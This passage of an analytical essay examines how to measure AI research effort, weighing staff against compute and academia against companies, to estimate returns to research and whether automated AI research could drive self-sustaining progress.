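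Many academics also don't need to train their own large models. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models most often used Meta's LLaMA models, which anyone can download. A university can often learn more by analyzing a model that a company has released than by spending its whole budget on training a weaker one.

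### How the criteria favour companies

The cost criterion makes the sector counts partly circular. A company can get a model onto the list just by spending enough on it, so the list isn't independent evidence that large budgets produce important models. Besiroglu and colleagues' description of the dataset didn't include this criterion, so the newer counts may favour industry more than the older ones did.

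The heavy-use criterion also favors companies, because they have customers and universities generally don't. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, that qualified only through wide use or deployment in a notable product. They still found the steep fall in academia's share of compute-intensive models, so this criterion can't have caused it.

Treating the best-performing models as notable also favors whoever can afford the most compute. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis which found that industry teams propose more state-of-the-art models. Useful research can fail this test. Epoch AI's example of a model that isn't notable comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, a paper that used small models to study how performance changes with scale and did not aim to set a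 record.

Citations are the criterion that suits academics best, but they take years to build up. A model from 2025 could hardly have had 5,000 citations by February 2026, though its cost or number of users might already have been known. Stanford HAI gave the same warning about the count of zero for 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same five-year period.

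The delay probably makes academia's recent share too low, but not by enough to change the finding that few notable models come from universities. If Epoch AI eventually added ten more academic models for 2025 and nothing else, academia would have 11 of 105 notable models, or about 10%.

The selection also depends partly on judgement. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) includes an older note in which the dataset's creators said they used "a subjective selection" for models from 2020 onward because the criteria were harder to assess. Epoch AI finds new models partly by following the news and the releases of leading laboratories, so it is more likely to miss a model from a small university group than one from Google.

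Counting notable models gives a university's small model the same weight as a company's largest, which makes academia look like a bigger user of compute than it is. Weighting the models by training compute would bring academia's share in 2025 close to zero. This weighting would be imprecise, however, because the database has training compute for only 38% of its models, and Epoch AI's most speculative estimates could be wrong by a factor of 30.

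The count of notable models can also exaggerate industry's share of research effort. OpenAI had 19 in 2025, but these weren't 19 separate research programmes, because successive models from one company share much of their code, data and staff.

### Universities still publish most of the papers

Between 2013 and 2023, universities went from leading in notable models to releasing very few, but their share of AI publications barely changed. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index found that they produced 85.9% of AI publications in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023, not counting papers with unknown affiliations. The total number of AI publications grew from about 102,000 to 242,000. If the shares also hold for the papers with unknown affiliations, universities published about 88,000 papers in 2013 and 206,000 in 2023, growing 9% a year.

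The 2026 edition puts academia's share at 68.1% for 2024, but this is probably not a real decline. With 258,000 publications that year, that share would mean universities published 15% fewer papers than the year before. The share of papers without a known country also rose, from about 21% to 39%, which Stanford HAI thinks reflects changes in the underlying records. Government's share rose from 4.9% to 12.4%. It seems more likely that the database changed how it classified institutions than that governments expanded their AI research so much in one year.

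Most papers have little influence, so Stanford HAI also looks at the 100 most-cited AI publications from each year. The table shows who wrote them.

| Year | Academia | Industry | Industry and academia together | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 2022 | 27 | 19 | 35 | 17 |
| 2023 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 26 |

Academics wrote or co-wrote at least 62 of the top 100 papers in every year. Industry's own count fell again in 2024, to six. Two papers from 2022 had authors whose sector was unknown.

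*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author has recently declined at five AI conferences. The share of papers at top AI conferences with funding from large technology companies also fell, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). These declines don't mean that companies were doing less important research. Stanford HAI notes that many company laboratories publish less often or leave out more details, and results that companies keep secret can't be cited.

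Companies are still publishing, though. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of AI preprints from industry doubled between 2023 and 2024, then rose another 20% in 2025. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which was about companies' share of conference papers, not their number of preprints. But paper counts leave out much of the work companies do, as model counts do for universities.

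Universities are well represented even in research on large models. Of about 6,500 papers on foundation models that Hao and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2024, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, while 36% were about adapting a model after pre-training and 49% were about running it. Pre-training was the only stage for which papers reported using significantly more GPUs.

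Nearly half of the papers proposed a new algorithm, and almost a third were empirical studies of existing models. Others introduced datasets or benchmarks. A university group could do any of this work without releasing a notable model, in which case Epoch AI's count would not include it. This breakdown does not show whether such work later improves the companies' models.

### What the falling share implies about research inputs

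Academia's small share of notable models is good evidence that universities carry out few of the largest training runs, but it is a poor measure of how fast their staff or compute is growing. Suppose universities double their compute in a year, while the compute needed to train a notable model quadruples. If they use the same fraction of their compute for such models as before, they can train only half as many.

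Academia's share of notable models can also fall without any change in inputs. If a university laboratory that used to train its own language models starts studying LLaMA instead, it may keep the same researchers and GPUs, but it no longer adds to the count of notable models.

The growth in academic papers suggests that universities were doing more research in 2023 than in 2013, but it doesn't show how fast academic labour grew. Evidence about university staff and compute is a better reason to think that academic inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and it doesn't depend on how many notable models universities released (one in 2025).

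## How are staff and compute combined into one measure of research effort?

OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff, so the growth of its research effort must lie somewhere between the two. To get a single figure for a company, economists average the log growth rates of its inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending:

growth rate of effort = s × growth rate of compute + (1 − s) × growth rate of staff

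Here, s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. If a company spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, growth in compute counts twice as much as growth in staff.

### Why spending shares can serve as weights

The correct weight for an input is its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when a company adds 1% more of that input and changes nothing else. Outsiders can't observe the elasticity, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it equals the input's share of spending if companies minimize their costs.

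Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on research compute and $100 million on researchers. If another million dollars of compute would add more to its research than another million dollars of staff, the company should move money from staff to compute until the last million adds the same amount either way. If the current split already meets that condition, 1% more compute costs $2 million and 1% more staff costs $1 million, so the extra compute adds twice as much research effort. The elasticities of research effort with respect to compute and staff therefore have the same 2:1 ratio as the spending.

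To turn this ratio into weights of two thirds and one third, we also have to assume that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. We can define research effort this way because it has no natural unit. A company with twice as many researchers will duplicate some work, but we can let the exponent λ in the equation for algorithmic efficiency account for that.

A bigger problem is that the argument assumes companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. In a chip shortage, a company may want more compute than its suppliers can deliver. Another million dollars of compute would then be worth more to it than another million dollars of staff, and the spending share would understate compute's importance. The salary share can also understate the importance of staff. If a company has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more leading researcher, that hire costs it more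 than the researcher's own salary. Companies also sign multi-year contracts for chips, so part of this year's spending reflects what managers expected a few years ago.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are informative even when companies get the balance wrong, because they show what the companies believe about the value of each input. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers wouldn't depend on prices, but they would be guesses about situations most managers have never been in.

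Another method is to subtract the growth in prices from the growth in total research spending. Suppose a company's research spending triples in a year, a log growth rate of 1.10. Two thirds of the spending goes to compute, which becomes 1.3 times cheaper, and the rest goes to staff, whose wages rise by 10%. The weighted average of prices falls by about 0.14 in log terms, so research effort grows by 1.24 in log terms, or 3.5-fold. If compute instead becomes 30% more expensive, as GPU rental did in early 2026, the same tripling of spending buys only 2.4 times as much research effort.

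This method therefore depends heavily on the price index, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index suits AI research. Compute usually gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. AI companies also haven't published their total research spending over time, so for now the weighted average of staff and compute is easier to calculate.

### OpenAI's returns to research

Ho and Whitfill used the weighted average to estimate the returns to research (r) at OpenAI for the period after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They based compute growth on OpenAI's yearly compute spending and labour growth on its headcount.

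| Quantity | Log growth rate | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7x |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3x |
| Research effort, with a weight of 0.67 on compute | 1.15 | 3.2x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3x |

Research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, which is about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

The weight of 0.67 on compute is the midpoint of two rough estimates of its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Ho and Whitfill got about 75% when they counted only research staff, added employees' stock pay, and used a broader definition of research spending. The choice of weight has little effect on r, which is 0.99 with a weight of 0.59 and 0.93 with a weight of 0.75.

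Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, five times the figure in the essay. With the same $700 million for salaries, compute's share would be 88% and r would be 0.88. This probably overstates compute's share, because the salary figure leaves out pay in stock. Whatever compute's share is, these growth rates keep r between 0.85 (counting only compute) and 1.29 (counting only staff).

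The growth rate of compute matters more than the weight given to it. If the 1.3 measures only growth in spending, it leaves out the fall in prices. Including the usual 1.3-fold yearly improvement in performance per dollar would raise compute growth to 1.56 and lower r to 0.83. But OpenAI's research compute grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.2 in 2025, more slowly than its total compute. Those rates would make r 1.31 or 1.04, respectively, although one year is a short period for a formula that assumes steady growth.

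### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

The largest uncertainty in r comes from estimating output. Ho's February 2026 article for Epoch AI collects estimates from several studies, including two by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Ho's best guess is higher than most because it allows for improvements in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. The last column of the table gives the log of each estimate divided by 1.15, the growth of OpenAI's research effort.

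| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 0.96 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x or 3.5x | 2x–40x | 0.96 or 1.09 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x–50x | 1.6 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x | 2.0 |
| Scher's best guess, 2025 | 20x | 2x–200x | 2.6 |

The second row has two figures because Ho lists the study's estimate as 3x while Cunningham and colleagues cite it as 3.5x. This small difference moves r across 1. Ho's 80% range corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.4.

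Ho and Whitfill used the 3x figure, which covers only pre-training. But OpenAI's staff and compute were also used for post-training, so the calculation compares all of the effort with part of the result, which makes r too low. Moving from 3x to 10x roughly doubles r in this calculation, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, whereas Ho writes that the change should raise estimates of r several-fold.

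The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have few AI models to compare. One method is to choose a level of performance and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which avoids such absurd results but requires more assumptions. Ho and colleagues' 2024 statistical model assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

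Even if a figure such as 10x is right, some of the gain may not come from the inputs in the formula. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is 44x, or about 1.9x a year. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a leading model needs, so the split between data and methods may differ for leading models.

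OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for training agents. A measure of research effort that includes only staff and compute leaves out this spending. If spending on data has grown faster than the other inputs, then research effort has grown faster than 1.15 and r is too high.

Larger training runs also account for part of the measured progress. In an experiment Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that adopted the Transformer and then scaled up its training runs would appear to make steady algorithmic progress, even if its researchers discovered nothing more.

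How much this inflates r depends on how people measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, which is too short a time for training runs to grow much. If so, the companies' internal estimates would contain little of this effect. But the companies haven't published them, and the studies in the table cover several years in which training runs grew enormously.

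New information from the companies suggests that outside studies may also have underestimated progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

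Suppose models improve in a year as much as they would have from a 12-fold increase in training compute. If outsiders think training compute grew fourfold, they attribute the remaining factor of three to better algorithms and data. If compute only doubled, the remaining factor is six, and r rises from 0.96 to 1.6. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not affect the growth rate, so it matters whether the errors have become larger for newer models.

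Progress may also have sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

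This doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company uses more training compute, and OpenAI's curve doesn't separate that effect from the effect of better algorithms. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up, which would explain at least some of the acceleration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. If this explanation is right, dividing the progress of those few months by the growth in research effort over the same months would be a mistake, because much of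 the effort came earlier.

If algorithmic progress really did accelerate, dividing its growth rate by that of research effort underestimates r, because effort was growing faster than needed to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

### If labour grows and compute does not

The correlation of 0.96 comes from a period when OpenAI's staff and compute grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow but the stock of chips would not.

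With a weight of 0.33 on labour, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26% (2^0.33 is 1.26). Increasing labour alone therefore adds a third as much to the growth of effort as increasing both labour and compute by the same proportion. The effective return on labour is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.3. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would add some research effort, but far too little to sustain the pace of progress.

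Compute's weight makes little difference to r, but a lot of difference here.

| Compute's weight | r when both inputs grow | Return when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.88 (with $5 billion of research compute) | 0.88 | 0.11 |

With the central weight, the return is about 0.7 even under the 10x estimate of efficiency growth, which gives an r of 2.0. For the return to exceed 1, r would have to be above 3.

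Forecasts that ignore this correction predict much faster progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use other estimates from Ho and Whitfill's essay, which are based on counts of papers and put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. They calculate that if AI systems took over all AI research and no other bottlenecks emerged, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Applying the same one-third weight to labour would reduce these values of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead. Chan and colleagues consider compute a possible bottleneck but find the evidence mixed.

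One reason for doubt is that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then both double, so the relevant figure is 0.96 rather than 0.3. But each experiment will still need just as much compute if researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the leading models, and companies use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to train equally capable ones with less compute.

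Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large training runs from small ones. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods, including the training that teaches models to reason, would probably have seemed useless on a model as small as GPT-2.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

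Fixed weights imply a particular degree of substitution between labour and compute. Under this assumption, more labour always helps, but a company with a fixed number of chips gets less and less from each additional researcher. Labour might replace compute more easily than the weights imply, for example if researchers can design experiments that need fewer chips. It might also replace compute much less easily, if researchers have to wait for chips.

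Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to describe how easily staff and compute can replace each other. If the cost of staff relative to compute rises by 1%, a company that minimises costs increases its compute per employee by σ%. Fixed weights correspond to a σ of 1. When σ is above 1, enough staff can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, no matter how many staff a company has. When σ is zero, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra staff add nothing without extra compute.

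Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared each company's ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If the estimate is right, a large supply of AI researchers could keep making progress on the same chips.

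But leading models grew over the same period, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model needed more compute each year. In a second model, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, even though computation became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of spending to compute, as expected if they couldn't easily replace experiments with staff. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

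These results support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that research compute that year was about nine times training compute.

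A wrong ratio would matter little if it were wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong". Their assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. The second model also uses training compute to help predict research compute, which they had calculated from training compute, so its almost perfect fit to the data is no reason to prefer it.

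The estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other two estimates are above it. The second model gives a value near or below zero in all of these checks, though every check relies on the same assumption about research compute.

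More recent experience counts against a σ of zero. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without compute becoming a bottleneck. If labour and compute had to be in fixed proportions, this could have happened only if companies had a lot of spare compute. With the fixed weights, an increase in labour of about eightfold would be enough. Davidson therefore still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

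### AI systems as a third input

Once AI agents do part of the research, companies have to divide their compute between running experiments and running the agents. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use three inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, and inference for research. They weight the growth rate of each input by its share of research spending.

The third input, inference for research, can matter even when its share is small, because it may grow very quickly. Suppose a company spends 60% of its research budget on experiments, 30% on staff and 10% on inference for research. Its experimental compute and staff grow at OpenAI's rates of 1.3 and 0.85, while inference grows tenfold, a log growth rate of 2.3. Research effort then grows at about 1.27 instead of 1.15, which would lower r from 0.96 to 0.87.

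Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference for research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but that could mean an increase from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect research effort, or from 0.2% to 20%, which would affect it a lot. The 12% that Anthropic reported for one week in July suggests that the share is no longer negligible, at least there.

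Spending on inference may also overstate its contribution to research. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The curve relating the agents' progress to spending comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about AI research in general.

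Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support within the companies that would have to provide the numbers.

### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Despite the missing data, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

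The calculation traces how a gain in one model's capabilities affects the next model's. A model that is one point better makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and a more capable next model. If the next model gains more than one point as a result, progress accelerates by itself.

To find the threshold, they set r to 1, which means a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. They estimate from Epoch AI's data on models and their training compute that each unit of log growth in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. A one-point gain therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

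They then compared this with what AI has achieved so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

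The true figure for this period is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. All these figures also measure gains in labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, even a fourfold gain raises research effort by only about 3% per point.

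But 9% is an average over 16 points, and AI has probably become useful to researchers mostly in the later part of that period. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the average over those points would be 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit from each additional point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

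The threshold depends on r, which in turn depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year while research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, so progress could sustain its own acceleration, but the lower estimates of 2% to 4% would still be below it.

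## What changes when academic research is counted too?

The estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI's returns to research (r) counts only OpenAI's own staff and compute. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where labour and compute have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill argue that counting academia too would therefore raise r.

Ho and Whitfill write only that the true returns are "possibly" higher. The evidence on staff and compute supports their claim that academic inputs grow more slowly, and higher returns follow arithmetically from that. The size of the effect is much harder to determine, because it depends on how much of the companies' progress comes from academic research.

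### How the mix of sectors affects total growth

GPU clusters are a convenient example, since private capacity grew about 2.7x a year between 2019 and early 2025 and public capacity about 1.8x. Suppose companies own 40 of every 100 chips, roughly their share in 2019. A year later, their 40 chips have become 108 and the public sector's 60 have also become 108, so the total has grown 2.16x. Now suppose companies own 80 of every 100 chips, as they did by 2025. Their 80 become 216 and the public sector's 20 become 36, so the total grows 2.52x. (This leaves out clusters with mixed ownership.)

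Total growth speeds up from 2.16x to 2.52x a year because the faster-growing sector becomes a larger part of the total, although neither sector's growth rate changes. Someone who saw only the total might mistake this shift for an acceleration in AI investment.

The log growth rate of the total rises from 0.77 to 0.92, while the rate for companies alone is 0.99 throughout. Leaving out the public sector overstates growth by 0.22 at first and 0.07 later. If all chips count equally, counting academia changes growth estimates most when they go back to the 2010s, and it will change them less as the companies' share rises.

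There is no reason to assume that all chips contribute equally to AI progress. A national laboratory's chips might be used mostly for climate simulations, while a university group with four GPUs might find a method that every company adopts. A measure of research effort should weight each sector by how much its research contributes.

### A worked example with academia

The growth of total research effort can be calculated in the same way as for staff and compute, as a weighted average of log growth rates:

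growth of total effort = (1 − w) × growth of company effort + w × growth of academic effort

Here, w is academia's weight, the percentage by which total effort rises when academic research rises by 1% and company research stays the same. OpenAI's effort grew at a log rate of 1.15 a year. Nobody has measured the growth of academic effort, so the table uses the rate for public clusters, 0.59, as a stand-in. Efficiency grows at 1.1, or threefold a year.

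| Academia's weight | Growth of total effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 9% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.26 |

Giving academic research a weight of about 9% is enough to raise r to 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion in the simplest model, mainly because OpenAI's r of 0.96 was already close to that. Even a weight of 50% raises r by less than a third, whereas replacing the threefold efficiency gain with Ho's later estimate of tenfold would double it.

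The assumed growth of academic effort is probably too high, because it covers only compute and includes national laboratories. If academic compute did grow 1.8x a year but academic labour grew only as fast as the number of university AI papers (about 9% a year), academic effort would grow at 0.42 a year. This uses the same weights as for OpenAI, two thirds on compute and one third on labour. Giving academia a weight of 20% would then produce an r of 1.10, and a weight of 50% an r of 1.40. A weight of about 7% would be enough for r to reach 1.

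A higher r doesn't necessarily make an intelligence explosion more likely. Suppose a company automates its own research while universities carry on as before. Doubling the company's effort then doubles only part of the total, so the return that matters for the feedback loop is (1 − w) × r, where w is the weight given to academia. This is 0.85 when w is 20% and 0.63 when w is 50%. Both are lower than the 0.96 we get by ignoring academia.

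The full r applies only if the AI researchers can also do the kind of work universities do. A company with millions of AI researchers could presumably assign some of them to that work, so the full r may be closer to the truth. Counting academia can raise r above 1, but if chips are fixed and labour has a weight of one third, even an r of 1.26 gives a return of only 0.42, which is still far below 1.

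### How much weight should academia have?

Spending shares can provide the weights for staff and compute within a company, because the company decides how to split its budget between them, but nobody splits a budget between OpenAI and the universities. OpenAI gets published research for free, so the amount universities spend on it is a poor measure of how useful it is to OpenAI.

The value of r would vary widely depending on which measure of academia's size we used as a weight. Using the public sector's share of cluster capacity, about 15% in early 2025, would make r 1.03. Using academia's share of notable models, 1% in 2025, would leave r at 0.96. Using academia's share of AI publications, about 85% in 2023, would make r 1.63. None of these shares measures how much academic research contributes to the companies' progress.

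Research at other companies also contributes to OpenAI's progress. Google researchers developed the Transformer and several later improvements to it. Microsoft researchers introduced residual connections in computer vision in 2015, and these were later used in language models.

Including other companies could change r about as much as including academia. The combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew about 1.7-fold in the year to 2025, a log growth rate of 0.53, compared with the 0.85 that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. With the lower staff rate and compute growth still at 1.3, research effort grows at 1.05 and r is also 1.05. Giving academia a weight of 20% has almost the same effect. This comparison is rough because the staff figures cover only one year, but it would be odd for an estimate to include universities and leave out Google DeepMind.

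Economists have the same difficulty in other fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, quote Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on why they couldn't estimate the returns to research on lighting. Good historical data exist for the price of light, but the price fell because of work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Bloom and colleagues didn't know how to measure all the relevant research, so they left lighting out of their study. Language models also depend on research in many places, including chip design and software tools.

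### Does the formula still work when the mix changes?

The formula for r assumes that effort and efficiency both grow steadily. With fixed weights, effort grows steadily as long as each sector does. If we instead add up the two sectors' resources, the total grows faster as the companies' share rises, as it did in the cluster example.

The formula can fail badly, as it does for computer chess. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew 55% a year, while its developers' testing grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 when they fitted the full model to the daily data. That model allowed for random fluctuations and for the sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

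The error from a changing mix of sectors is probably much smaller. When effort starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, and dividing the two growth rates during this time makes r too low. The delay depends on β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and efficiency triples every year, the gap closes by about two thirds each year. The rise from 0.77 to 0.92 in the cluster example took six years, so r would be only 2% or 3% too low.

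The error would be larger if β were small. Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of β for computer vision is 0.99, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 4.05. If β were 0.22, the estimate of r would be about a tenth too low. Not knowing academia's weight is a bigger problem.

### Do academic ideas work at the companies' scale?

Ho and Whitfill mention in a footnote one objection to their argument, which is that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful because it isn't clear that they work in very large training runs. If so, academia should be given a small weight, however many papers it publishes.

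In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much various improvements depend on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

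Most of the changes tested each made training less than twice as efficient, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the improvements they didn't test added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, or at most about 1.5x a year. The estimate of 22,000-fold would imply 2.5x a year.

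They attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer.

The other change was in how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of data. Two years later researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small training runs, but the waste increases with scale.

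Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute that developers used in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The two scale-dependent changes contributed about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the gain on a log scale. The extrapolation is very long, because their largest test models had only 29 million parameters. It also assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

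Both of these changes came from companies, which supports giving academia a small weight. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. A university group that trains small models gains only a fraction of what a company gains from the same published method.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at large scale but helps little, or even does harm, at small scale. In their tests on small versions of GPT-2, three compute-independent improvements together made training about 3.5 times as efficient: layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode the order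 of words; and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. The compute-dependent improvements they tested didn't help the smaller models.

Their estimates for the compute-dependent improvements are much larger, but they come from published results rather than their own experiments. For example, the Transformer's original translation tests imply a 20- to 50-fold gain. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the same research, Josephson (2025) suggests that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

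This 99% understates the importance of the compute-independent improvements. Efficiency gains multiply, so we should compare them in logs, as the formula for r does. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 50 times and the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, at about 7 times. Together, these give 140 to 350 times. A further gain of 3.5 times would be about a fifth of the total in logs, not 1%. This calculation is rough because improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 times gave a gain of only 7.9 times in practice.

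Improvements that help at every scale therefore account for about 12% to 20% of the gains in these two studies. If universities had produced all of these improvements and no others, a weight in this range would put r between 1.02 and 1.06. This is only an illustration, because universities and companies have both produced improvements of each type.

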